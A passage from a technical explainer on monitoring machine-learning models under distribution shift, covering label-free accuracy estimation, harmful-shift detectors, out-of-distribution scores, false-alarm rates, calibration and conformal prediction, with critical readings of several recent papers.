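Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's predicted and true rank. A ρ of 1 means the predicted order matches the true order, 0 means the two orders have no relation, and −1 means the predicted order is the reverse of the true one. The researchers call a method effective on a dataset if ρ is above 0.7.

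| Dataset | What changed | ATC | DoC | Agreement | Effective methods, of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Synthetic corruption | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 9 |
| ImageNet-C | Synthetic corruption | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.93 | 4 |
| TinyImageNet-C | Synthetic corruption | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.74 | 2 |
| NICO++ | Background | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.93 | 9 |
| ImageNetV2 | Data collection | 0.99 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 5 |
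| iWildCam | Wildlife cameras | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Camelyon17 | Hospital | 0.30 | −0.51 | −0.64 | 2 |
| CelebA | Share of blond men | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0 |
| CheXpert | Share of ill women | 0.05 | −0.75 | −0.53 | 1 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that current methods handle synthetic corruptions well but generally fail on natural shifts. The table shows exceptions to both conclusions, and the best methods did better than that summary suggests. Of the 25 datasets without synthetic corruptions, ATC and agreement were each effective on 16, and DoC on three. The failures matter most where the correlation is negative. For example, a hospital that used agreement to choose among the Camelyon17 tumour detectors would have tended to pick a worse one.

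Confident errors probably explain much of the failure on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. Most blond people in the training data are women, so models learn to associate blond hair with women and confidently label blond men as not blond. The test also had only 180 photographs, so each model's measured accuracy could be off by up to about seven points, and this random variation may have lowered the correlation. The researchers suggest that NICO++ was easier because new backgrounds cause mostly covariate shift and little concept shift.

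A high rank correlation doesn't guarantee a good estimate for any one model. If a method overestimates every model's accuracy by 20 points, it still ranks them correctly. ODP-Bench is therefore better evidence about choosing between models than about deciding whether one model is good enough to use.

Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues (2025), in *ALSA*, published in August 2025, tried to improve on confidence by using logits, the raw scores that a classifier turns into probabilities. The conversion loses information. Scores of 2 and 1 for two classes give the same probabilities as scores of 12 and 11, about 73% and 27%, although the model may be right more often in one case than in the other. ALSA places reference points, called anchors, among the scores from the validation data. Each anchor raises or lowers the estimated chance that a nearby answer is right:

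P(right) = 1/(1 + e^−I), where I = Σ pⱼ exp(−vⱼ² dⱼ²)

Here dⱼ is the distance from anchor j to the case, pⱼ is the size and direction of the anchor's influence, and vⱼ sets how quickly that influence fades. Training on the labelled validation data sets the anchors' positions and the values of pⱼ and vⱼ. The estimated accuracy is the average of P(right) over the new cases. If a case is far from every anchor, ALSA assumes that the model is guessing.

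The researchers' own tests gave these average errors, in percentage points.

| New data | DoC | ATC | ALSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office objects, new image source | 34.5 | 41.6 | 7.8 |
| Product reviews, one changed mix of groups | 2.2 | 5.9 | 1.0 |
| Waterbirds, changed mix of groups | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| ImageNetV2 | 2.7 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| CIFAR-10-C | 6.4 | 2.3 | 4.2 |

ALSA's error stayed below 10 points on every dataset, while every other method exceeded 10 on at least one, as Liu and colleagues note. ALSA therefore seems less likely to make very large errors, but it was less accurate than ATC on ImageNetV2 and CIFAR-10-C. ODP-Bench did not include ALSA, and the rank correlations it reports cannot be compared with ALSA's errors in points. The Waterbirds result is also weak evidence about hard shifts between groups, because every method in that test was within 1.6 points. When ODP-Bench used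 only the worst-served group of Waterbirds, ATC's correlation was 0.22.

### Detecting only harmful shifts

A developer may not need an exact estimate, only a warning when accuracy has fallen. Two-sample tests are unsuitable for this because they also react to changes that don't affect accuracy. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, propose a test called D3M, which looks for new cases where slightly different versions of a model would give different answers:

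1. Train a model whose final layer allows for a range of plausible outputs instead of one fixed output per case.
2. Take a batch of held-out familiar cases. Draw many alternative sets of answers from the range, measure how often each set differs from the model's normal answers, and keep the highest disagreement rate. Repeat this for many batches.
3. Do the same with a batch of new cases. Raise an alarm if its highest disagreement rate is above, say, 90% of the rates for familiar batches.

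With this limit, about one familiar batch in ten causes a false alarm. The table shows how often D3M raised an alarm at each batch size on three shifts known to reduce accuracy.

| New data | 10 cases | 20 cases | 50 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease patients at another hospital | 38% | 25% | 69% |
| New version of CIFAR-10 photographs | 40% | 45% | 74% |
| Tumour images from another hospital | 89% | 93% | 99% |

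The heart disease results varied greatly between training runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points for batches of 50. An earlier method, Detectron, did better in most of these tests, but it needs the original training data and has to retrain a model for each check. D3M needs neither, which is useful for a hospital that can't keep old patient records on the device running the model.

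Nguyen and colleagues also tested D3M on hospital records, using a model that predicts whether a patient will die within 14 days. When they trained the model on data from before 2018 and used it on later patients, its performance hardly changed, and D3M rarely raised an alarm. They then trained the model on adults aged 18 to 52 and added more and more older patients to the test data. The model's performance fell, and D3M detected the change. The other methods detected it too, so D3M's main advantage in this hospital was fewer false alarms.

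*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) adapted the idea to tabular foundation models, which learn from millions of artificial tables and can then classify the rows of a new table from a set of labelled examples, without further training. The paper's monitor, CALD, briefly trains the model's output layers to stay correct on a small set of labelled familiar cases but change the model's original answers on the new batch. These goals conflict if the batch is familiar, so the loss on the labelled cases stays high. The loss falls if the batch is very different, because the model can change its answers there with little effect on the labelled cases. CALD raises an alarm when the loss is lower than in 95% of trials with familiar batches.

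The researchers tested CALD on 14 datasets with two such models, TabPFN and TabICL, using batches of 128 cases. They called a shift harmful if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 points, the smallest drop they could establish with 1,280 labelled cases. With TabICL, CALD detected at least 99% of the changed batches on six of the seven harmful shifts and 71% on the other. With TabPFN, it detected only 19% of the changed batches on tumour images and 46% on Waterbirds.

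CALD raised fewer false alarms than most of the 15 methods the study compared it with, but it still raised many. In data on the readmission of diabetes patients, CALD raised an alarm on at least 92% of batches with either model, even though accuracy rose by 2.3 points. It also raised an alarm on almost every batch of bank marketing data, where accuracy fell by 4.4 points. The study counts these as false alarms, though a bank might well want to know about a drop of that size.

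According to the paper, any monitor of this kind should be expected to raise some false alarms. Accuracy changes only when cases move into or out of the regions where the model is wrong, but a monitor cannot locate those regions without labels, so it also reacts to movement elsewhere. The researchers exclude pure label shift, concept shift and engineering errors from the method's scope, so a broken data pipeline could harm a model without triggering an alarm.

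### When to buy labels, and what 100 can establish

A small labelled sample avoids the impossibility result because it provides some of the right answers. If developers choose the cases at random from current inputs and label them correctly, they can use the sample to measure accuracy under any type of shift. Labelling a sample is worthwhile when a wrong estimate would have serious consequences, a new subgroup has appeared, the model may rely on a shortcut, or two label-free estimates disagree.

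Some labels are unavailable at any price until the outcome occurs. A radiologist can label 100 X-rays this week, but nobody can say today which new borrowers will default. The first loan labels to arrive may also be unrepresentative, because a loan can default in its first month but takes years to repay on schedule.

If a model is right on 75 of 100 random cases, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 66% to 82%, which is wide but excludes 90%. If it is right on 90, the interval runs from about 83% to 94%, so accuracy could still have fallen by several points.

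Suppose a model was 90% accurate on familiar data, and its developers decide in advance to investigate if it gets 84 or fewer of 100 new cases right. The table shows how often they would investigate.

| True accuracy on new data | Chance of an investigation |
|---|---|
| 90% | 4% |
| 85% | 43% |
| 80% | 87% |
| 75% | 99% |

One hundred labels will therefore usually reveal a drop of ten points but often miss a drop of five.

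When a model's true accuracy is 75%, an estimate from 100 labeled examples is off by about 3.5 percentage points on average. ATC's average error was 0.8 points on ImageNet's natural shifts but 11.4 points on new subtypes of living things. Without labels, a developer cannot be sure which of these cases applies.

Developers can also use the labels to check the assumption behind a label-free estimate. In the earlier ATC example, 1,500 of 2,000 new cases were above the confidence threshold. If developers label 100 of those 1,500 at random and the model is right on all of them, they can be 95% confident that it is wrong on at most 3% of its high-confidence answers. Overall accuracy is then at least about 73%, even if every low-confidence answer is wrong. If the model is wrong on 30 of the 100, the estimate of 75% is almost certainly too high, a problem developers would miss if they labelled only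 the least confident cases.

A sample of 100 is too small to judge most subgroups. If a tenth of patients are children, the sample will contain about ten children. Eight right answers out of ten are consistent with an accuracy anywhere from 49% to 94%. The sample can also miss rare failures. A fault that affects 1% of cases has a 37% chance of not appearing in it.

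## Flagging single inputs that are unlike the training data

Testing a model on a labelled sample of new cases shows how often it is wrong, but not whether a doctor should rely on its answer for a particular scan. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is meant to help with such decisions. A detector scores how much each input differs from the training data. If the score passes a threshold, the system refuses to answer or refers the input to a person. A detector has to score each input as it arrives, whereas methods for finding outliers in a dataset can compare all the points at once.

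Developers usually set the threshold without any examples of outliers. They score held-out familiar inputs and choose the threshold that lets 95% of them through. Once in use, the detector will also flag about 5% of familiar inputs.

### Scores based on the model's outputs

The simplest score is the model's own confidence. Classifiers usually calculate their probabilities from the logits z with the softmax function:

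p_k = e^(z_k) / Σ e^(z_j)

An input can be flagged when the model's confidence, called the maximum softmax probability (MSP), is low. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed this method in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, and *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits them with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection". They reasoned that a classifier tends to be less confident on unfamiliar inputs, even if its confidence is too high to take literally. A classifier of handwritten digits had an average confidence of 91% on images of random noise, but it was usually more confident on real digits, so MSP separated the two with an AUROC of 0.90, where 0.5 would be chance.

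Unlike MSP, the energy score also reflects the overall size of the logits:

E(x) = −ln Σ e^(z_j)

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed flagging inputs with high energy, because training tends to raise the logit of the right class on familiar inputs, which lowers their energy. Logits of 2 and 1 give the same confidence as logits of 12 and 11, but the first pair has an energy of −2.3 and the second −12.3. In one of the paper's examples, a classifier of small photographs had a confidence of 1.00 on a familiar image and 0.99 on a picture of a house number, while the energies were −11.19 and −7.11. The paper also shows that ln(MSP) equals the energy plus the largest logit. Familiar inputs tend to have a low energy and a high largest logit, so the two partly cancel in MSP.

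Familiar inputs usually have low energy, but ordinary training doesn't guarantee this. Adding the same amount to every logit changes the energy but not the probabilities, so the training loss stays the same. *TriScore* (2026) notes that some classes get larger logits than others regardless of the input, and subtracts each class's average logit before calculating the energy. The best score depends on the network. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025), MSP worked best for one type of network, energy for another and the largest logit alone for a third.

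### Scores based on distance

Other detectors use a network's features, the numbers it computes just before the logits. One method applies the Mahalanobis distance, used earlier for height and weight, to these features. Developers calculate the mean feature vector μ_c of each class c and a covariance matrix Σ for all the classes. The score for an input with features h(x) is its squared distance to the nearest class:

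D²(x) = min over c of (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c)

The method assumes that each class forms an elliptical cloud. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, tested this assumption and found that the features of each class did not follow a normal distribution. Their own method makes no assumption about the shape of the data:

1. Scale the feature vector of every training example to a length of 1 and store it.
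2. Scale the features of the new input in the same way.
3. Calculate its distance to every stored vector and take the k-th smallest.
4. Flag the input if this distance is above the threshold.

One study with 50,000 training images used the distance from an input to its 50th nearest training image (k = 50). With k = 1, a single unusual training image could make a similar outlier look familiar.

### How the choice of test outliers shapes the result

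To evaluate a detector, researchers usually mix familiar test inputs with inputs from another dataset and measure how well the detector's score separates the two. Besides AUROC, they report the false-positive rate at a 95% true-positive rate (FPR95). These studies count familiar inputs as the positives, so a false positive is an outlier that the detector accepts as familiar. FPR95 is therefore the share of outliers that the detector misses when its threshold lets 95% of familiar inputs through.

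Sun and colleagues compared several scores on one network trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, measuring the share of outliers that each score missed.

| Test outliers | MSP | Energy | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 60% | 54% | 9% | 28% |
| Scenes (LSUN) | 45% | 10% | 68% | 19% |
| Scenes (iSUN) | 55% | 28% | 6% | 25% |
| Textures | 66% | 55% | 23% | 27% |
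| Places (Places365) | 62% | 43% | 84% | 48% |
| Average | 58% | 38% | 38% | 29% |

The Mahalanobis distance is the best of the four on iSUN and the worst on Places365, so its ranking depends on which dataset a researcher tests on. Energy and Mahalanobis have the same average but fail on different outliers. The average also depends on which five datasets the researchers included.

Comparisons between detectors also depend on the measure used. When Liu and colleagues replaced MSP with energy on a CIFAR-10 network, the average share of missed outliers fell from 51% to 33%, but AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%. On textures, energy missed fewer outliers than MSP but had a lower AUROC.

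Outliers that resemble the training data are the hardest to detect. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a program to label parts of speech in newspaper text. MSP separated this text from tweets with an AUROC of 0.80, but the AUROC was only 0.61 for blogs, which are closer in style to newspapers. Sun and colleagues found a similar gap with an improved network trained to place images of the same class close together. Their detector missed 11% of the outliers in the five datasets above, but 39% when the outliers were everyday objects and animals from CIFAR-100, a companion dataset to CIFAR-10. A hospital is more likely to receive scans from a slightly different machine than pictures of house numbers, so results on very different outliers are a poor guide to how well a detector would work there.

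### The critique by Li and colleagues

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that better scores cannot solve the problem. A classifier learns only the features that distinguish its own classes, so if these are cars and trucks, nothing in its training makes it learn how either differs from a dog. When the researchers trained a small network on cars and trucks and then gave it pictures of dogs, it classified the dogs as trucks with nearly the same confidence it had for real trucks, so no confidence threshold could have separated them.

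Confidence can also be low on familiar inputs. Many photographs in ImageNet show several objects, such as a keyboard and a mouse on a desk, so more than one label may be right. The models were much less certain about these photographs than about others, even though both kinds come from the training population. When the researchers tried to separate these photographs from ImageNet-OOD, a collection of images of objects outside the categories the models had learned, the AUROC was only about 0.6. Across 14 image models and three sets of outliers, maximum softmax probability (MSP) missed 66.5% of the outliers on average.

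They found the same problem in a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. MSP missed 96% of the sentence pairs in a dataset based on image captions and 83% of those in one based on Wikipedia questions. But the caption dataset poses the same task as the training data, so many of the model's confident answers there may have been right, in which case missing those outliers did little harm.

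Distance scores fail when the features do not capture what makes an input different. A network that learned to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy gave dogs almost the same features as cats. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the three training classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

To measure how much information larger networks' features contain, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar images and outliers. A real detector would not have the outliers to train on. Even with this advantage, the classifier could not fully separate ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible for any method that uses the same features, which is slightly too strong because a non-linear classifier might separate images that a linear one cannot.

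An input can also be far from the training data for reasons unrelated to whether it is familiar. When the researchers used the outliers to pick the most relevant directions in the features, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 points on average. But the directions that helped most with ImageNet-OOD made the method worse at detecting textures and wildlife photographs. Developers who don't know which outliers will arrive cannot choose the right directions in advance.

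### Whether larger models or outlier training help

Larger models reduce the problem. MSP missed 83% of ImageNet-OOD with a small network, ResNet-18, and 56% with a very large one pretrained on images from across the internet. But the linear classifier's error on the large network's features was still over 5%, even though it had been trained on the outliers. Some of the apparent gains from pretraining may also come from overlap between the training and test data. ImageNet-OOD consists of images from ImageNet-21K, and several of the best detectors used models pretrained on that dataset.

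Another remedy is to include outliers in training and teach the model to be uncertain about them. Liu and colleagues similarly fine-tuned their network to give outliers high energy, and the average share of missed outliers fell from 33% to 3%. Li and colleagues found that training with outliers improved detection on most of their datasets, but not on handwritten digits, which looked little like the outliers used in training. They also found that it reduced accuracy by over 10% on altered or newly collected pictures of the familiar classes, because a model that learns to be unsure about unusual inputs also becomes unsure about unusual pictures of familiar things, such as a blurred photograph of a cat.

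Adding a class for "anything else" has the same weakness. The researchers trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It put bottles and cans in the extra class but often misclassified hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than cups.

Developers can also train a generative model, which learns what the inputs themselves look like, instead of using a classifier. Li and colleagues object that rare inputs aren't necessarily unfamiliar. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of cats and dogs, but the cats belong to 10 breeds and the dogs to 1,000. A model that learned the frequency of each breed would rate every dog 100 times rarer than every cat, although both are familiar. In their tests, an image-generating model failed badly at detecting textures but did reasonably well on wildlife photographs.

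### Flags as warnings of likely errors

A detector that flags hard inputs as unfamiliar can still be useful for catching errors. A photograph with several objects is familiar, but the model is more likely to misclassify it, so it is worth checking. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested error detection separately. On familiar images, maximum softmax probability (MSP) distinguished right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.97 for handwritten digits, 0.93 for CIFAR-10 and 0.87 for CIFAR-100.

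In *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, Bomatter and Gouk (2026) tested both uses on recordings of brain activity. Their classifier labels two-second segments as normal or abnormal. They created unfamiliar data through changes that could occur in a hospital, such as supplying recordings at 200 measurements per second to a model that expects 100. MSP had an AUROC of 0.38 for detecting this change, worse than chance, because the model tended to be more confident on the faulty data. The model's confidence still predicted which answers were right, except at the very highest confidence levels, where accuracy dropped.

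They compared MSP with SITN, a detector based on a generative model. SITN had an AUROC of 0.99 for the same change. The next table shows accuracy after each detector rejected some segments. In the mixed data, half the segments have the wrong sampling rate.

| Detector | Familiar data: answered | Familiar data: accuracy | Mixed data: answered | Mixed data: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 80.5% | 100% | 67.5% |
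| MSP | 88.1% | 83.8% | 89.2% | 69.3% |
| SITN | 98.5% | 80.8% | 49.5% | 80.7% |
| Both | 86.9% | 84.1% | 43.7% | 84.1% |

Refusing the least confident 12% of segments raised accuracy by more than three points on familiar data, so the defence holds there, but it barely helped on the mixed data. The figures imply that the classifier was right on only about 55% of the faulty segments, yet MSP let most of them through. SITN let through only about one in 200.

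SITN's success also suggests that generative models can work better than the critique implies, at least for this kind of data. But Bomatter and Gouk helped develop SITN, and the changes to the data were artificial. SITN's AUROC was only 0.60 for the mildest change, a filter that removed a little of the slowest brain activity.

Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, also recommend two scores with separate thresholds, so that the system answers only if the input looks familiar and the model is confident. In their image tests, adding the second score clearly helped with outliers very different from the training data, but only marginally with similar ones. One of their main measures uses the best pair of thresholds for the test data, so two scores can never do worse on it than one. Developers without labelled outliers could not find that pair, so their gains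 would probably be smaller.

Improving a detector's ability to find either outliers or model errors can make it worse at finding the other. In one experiment, a different training method made a classifier better at identifying handwritten digits as outliers but worse at ranking its own errors. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) likewise cites studies in which methods designed for outliers were generally poor at finding errors. Some errors are unrelated to unfamiliar inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a model that failed to learn a particular traffic sign because of its training settings. If the sign was in the training data, even a perfect out-of-distribution detector would not flag it.

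### Why most flags can be false alarms

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when unusual inputs are rare. If 1% of 10,000 inputs are unusual, a detector that flags 95% of the unusual inputs and 5% of the ordinary ones will flag 95 unusual inputs and 495 ordinary ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual inputs | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Ordinary inputs | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
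| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 flags, or 16%, are right. In general, if a share π of inputs are unusual, and the detector flags a share d of these and a share f of the ordinary ones, the share of flags that are right is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

With the same detector, 68% of flags are right if one input in ten is an outlier, and 2% are right if one in a thousand is. AUROC is the same in each case because it doesn't depend on how common outliers are. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore also report measures based on the share of flags that are right.

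Catching 95% of outliers is optimistic for many detectors. In the ImageNet tests, MSP missed 66.5% of them on average. A detector that misses that many and still flags 5% of ordinary inputs raises about 529 flags, of which about 34 (6%) are for actual outliers. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more outliers. To catch 95 of the 100 unusual inputs and have half its flags be correct, a detector could flag no more than 1% of the ordinary ones.

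The model can still be wrong on an ordinary input that was mistakenly flagged as unusual. If it is wrong on 30% of the 495 flagged ordinary inputs and on all 95 flagged unusual ones, it is wrong on about 244 of the 590 flagged inputs (41%). Developers should therefore check a sample of flagged inputs and measure both how often the model was wrong and how often the input was unusual.

The total number of flags can also help reveal a change in the inputs, even when no single flag is informative. If all 10,000 inputs were ordinary, the detector would raise about 500 flags, give or take 43. A total of 590 is therefore good evidence that something has changed, even though five out of six flags are false alarms.

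### What to do with a flagged input

Refusing to answer is easy for the operator and safe if the user can manage without an answer, as with an app that identifies garden plants. In a clinic, a refusal may delay treatment. A system can also refuse members of small groups more often, because the training data contains few examples similar to them. If it refuses 40% of patients in a group that makes up 2% of the total, and 5% of everyone else, the overall refusal rate is only 5.7%. Developers need to measure the rate for each subgroup to notice the difference.

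Referring flagged inputs to a person can produce a correct answer, but it takes time. If each review takes ten minutes, the 590 flags in the example take 98 hours, or about an hour for each unusual input found. Reviewers who see mostly false alarms may also start approving the model's answers without looking closely. Even an expert may be wrong about a very unusual case.

The threshold should depend on these costs. If a review always gives the right answer, it is worthwhile when

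probability that the model is wrong × cost of a wrong answer > cost of a review

Bomatter and Gouk's system refused familiar-looking segments when the model's estimated chance of being right was below 60%. That threshold makes sense if a refusal or a review is 40% as bad as a wrong answer. If a wrong answer is ten times as bad as a review, the system should refer every case with less than a 90% chance of being right. This calculation is unreliable for unfamiliar inputs, because the estimated chances come from familiar data.

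A system that has to act before a person can examine a flagged input can fall back on a simpler rule. A self-driving car, for example, can slow down when it detects an odd object on the road. The rule will also apply to every false alarm, so it can do more harm than good. Suppose a lender's model is right on 85% of flagged ordinary applications and 40% of flagged unusual ones, while a simple rule based on income is right on 75% of both. Using the rule for all 590 flagged applications gains about 33 right decisions on the unusual ones but loses about 50 on the ordinary ones. The rule may still be the better choice if the model's errors on unusual applications are much more costly. The fallback also has to work when the model fails, and a rule based on income will fail too if a fault in the income data caused the flag.

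## Whether stated confidence stays reliable when the data change

A clinic that refers a model's answers to a doctor when their confidence is below 90% relies on the model being calibrated. A model is calibrated if its answers with 80% confidence are correct 80% of the time, and likewise at every other level. Developers can measure and correct calibration with labelled data, but the correction may not hold in a different population.

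### How to measure calibration

The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Developers sort a model's answers into bins by confidence and compare the accuracy in each bin with the average confidence there:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and n is the total. The table shows an example with 1,000 answers.

| Bin | Answers | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap in points |
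|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 200 | 60% | 55% | 5 |
| 70–90% | 300 | 80% | 70% | 10 |
| 90–100% | 500 | 95% | 90% | 5 |

ECE = 0.2 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 6.5 points

A model can have a low ECE and still be useless. If half of all mail is spam, a filter that gives every message a 50% chance of being spam has an ECE of zero. The Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), distinguishes this filter from a useful one. The useless filter scores 0.25, while a filter that is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time gets a lower, and therefore better, score of 0.09.

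Bins with few answers also inflate ECE. In a bin of 100 answers at 80% confidence, a perfectly calibrated model would by chance show an average gap of about three percentage points between confidence and accuracy.

### Temperature scaling and the assumption behind it

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that neural networks' confidence typically differed from their accuracy by an average of 4 to 10 percentage points, a measure called expected calibration error (ECE). The larger networks in their tests tended to be more overconfident. They suggest that once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, further training can still lower the loss by raising the network's confidence.

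Temperature scaling corrects this with a single number T, which divides the logits before the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

p_k = e^(z_k/T) / Σ e^(z_j/T)

Developers choose the T that makes the right answers in a validation set most probable. A T above 1 lowers the model's confidence. The order of the classes stays the same, so accuracy does not change.

For example, logits of 4 and 0 for two classes give a confidence of 98%. If such answers are right only 88% of the time, dividing the logits by a temperature T of 2 gives 2 and 0, which lowers the confidence to 88%. On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling reduced the ECE of a 110-layer network from 16.5 to 1.3 points. A more flexible correction with thousands of parameters raised the ECE to 25.5 points because it overfitted a small validation set.

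Guo and colleagues assume that the training, validation and test data come from the same distribution. Suppose blurred photographs start to arrive, and answers with logits of 4 and 0 are now right only 73% of the time. With the old temperature T, the model's confidence in these answers stays at 88%. A T of 4 would lower it to 73%, but developers cannot find that value without labels for the new photographs.

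Calibration can fail even if the model's accuracy on each kind of input stays the same. Suppose the earlier classifier, which is right on 95% of day images and 60% of night images, gives 91.5% confidence on every image. On the original test, with 10% night images, its ECE is zero. When half the images are night images, its accuracy is 77.5% and its ECE is 14 points. If it instead gave 95% confidence on day images and 60% on night images, it would stay calibrated on any mixture of the two. Developers should therefore check calibration within each subgroup as well as overall.

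### The first large comparison under shift

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues carried out the first large comparison of confidence estimates on changed data, using images, text and records of clicks on online adverts. They applied 16 types of distortion, each at five severities, to CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images, and replaced a growing share of the category values in the advert data with random ones.

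They compared an uncorrected network with several alternatives, including temperature scaling, dropout and ensembles. Dropout here means running a network many times with random parts switched off and averaging the results. An ensemble averages the probabilities from several networks trained with different random starting points. If three networks each give "cat" 95%, the average is also 95%. On an unfamiliar picture, two might give "cat" 95% and the third 5%, which lowers the average to 65%.

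In the table, a quarter of the changed test sets had an ECE above the figure shown, in percentage points.

| Data | No correction | Temperature scaling | Dropout | Ensemble of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 28.8 | 18.0 | 17.4 | 11.0 |
| ImageNet | 16.4 | 12.9 | 10.9 | 5.3 |
| Advert clicks | 13.5 | 14.9 | 11.6 | 14.1 |

Every method's calibration got worse as the shift grew, and good calibration on familiar data did not usually carry over to changed data. Temperature scaling helped on the distorted images, but on the adverts it did worse than no correction.

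Ovadia and colleagues conclude that ensembles performed best on most measures. On the advert data, however, ensembles had a slightly higher ECE than the uncorrected network, although they had the best Brier score at most levels of change. Doubling the width of a single network brought no similar gain on images, so the ensembles' advantage there did not come simply from having more parameters. An ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit but needs about five times the computation of one network.

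Ensembles were the best method in a test on DNA sequences that included bacteria absent from training, but fewer than 65% of their answers with at least 90% confidence were right. Ensembles help less when their members rely on the same shortcut.

The best method on an easy dataset may not be the best elsewhere. On handwritten digits, the most reliable method under large shifts learns a range of values for each network weight, but Ovadia and colleagues found it difficult to get this method to work on larger datasets such as ImageNet.

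*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes that differences in overall confidence between older and newer models can hide other trends in calibration. It uses temperature scaling to remove these differences.

### A safety classifier that stayed confident while guessing

More recent evidence concerns safety classifiers, which check text for harmful content. Some take embeddings from a language model as input. When developers update the language model, the same comment can get a different embedding, so the classifier's inputs shift even though people write as before.

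In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) simulated a change in the data. They used two Qwen language models to compute embeddings of 10,000 online comments, half of them toxic. They then trained a logistic regression classifier on 7,000 of the comments and added random noise to the embeddings of 2,000 others.

Before noise was added, the AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.90. With noise at σ = 0.028, the AUROC fell to 0.50 and accuracy fell to 51.7%, no better than guessing. Average confidence fell only from 85% to 73%, and 72% of the errors had a confidence above 80%. At the highest noise level, the expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 1.2 to 22.6 points.

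A classifier's confidence can stay high even when noise changes its answer, because confidence depends only on how far the score is from zero. The sign of the score determines the answer. For example, a score of +2 means "toxic" with 88% confidence. If noise lowers the score by 4, to −2, the classifier answers "harmless" with the same 88% confidence.

Sahoo and colleagues simulated a much larger change than they claim. They say that noise with σ = 0.02 turns an embedding by about 1°, but their formula adds noise of that size to each of the embedding's 896 numbers. The noise therefore has a total length of about 0.02 × √896 = 0.6, compared with 1 for the embedding, and turns the embedding by about 31°.

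In one version of the experiment, the paper also reports that AUROC falls to about chance when every embedding moves by the same small amount in the same direction. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's formulas, because such a shift changes all the scores of a linear classifier by nearly the same amount, so their order, and therefore the AUROC, should hardly change.

The paper's calibration figures are also inconsistent, because a chart gives errors of 6.1 and 26.9 points instead of 1.2 and 22.6. The researchers used one random seed, did not test a real model update, and say they don't know how large the drift is in real updates. They also conclude that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, makes toxic comments harder to separate from harmless ones. But they compared a model with 0.6 billion parameters to a tuned one with 4 billion, so size could explain the difference.

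The study is therefore better evidence that a classifier can fail without a large fall in confidence than that small updates cause such failures. Sahoo and colleagues recommend retraining the classifier after every update of the language model and checking it on fresh labels, which is sensible whether or not small updates cause the failures. They measured the confidence of a small classifier, so their results do not show whether a language model's confidence in its own answers stays calibrated on changed prompts.

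### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed in the 1990s, replaces a confidence figure with a set of answers that should contain the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. This rate is called coverage. The simplest version has four steps:

1. Train a model, and set aside labelled calibration cases that it was not trained on.
2. Give each calibration case a score for how badly the right answer fits the model's prediction. For a number, this can be the size of the error. For a class, it can be 1 minus the probability that the model gave the right class.
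3. Sort the n scores and take the one in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, where α is the error target. This is the threshold.
4. For a new case, include every answer whose score is at or below the threshold.

Suppose a hospital has 99 calibration scores for a model that predicts the length of patients' stays, and sets an error target of 10%. The threshold is the 90th smallest score, because 0.9 × (99 + 1) = 90. If that score is three days and the model predicts a stay of five days, the prediction set runs from two to eight days. For a classifier with a threshold of 0.7, the set contains every class to which the model assigns a probability of at least 30%.

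The guarantee requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Cases drawn independently from one population meet this condition. The new score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. In general, coverage is at least 1 − α and, if no scores are tied, at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

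This holds for any model, though a poor model gives larger sets. It also holds for small samples, but with fewer than nine calibration scores, a 10% error target gives a set containing every possible answer.

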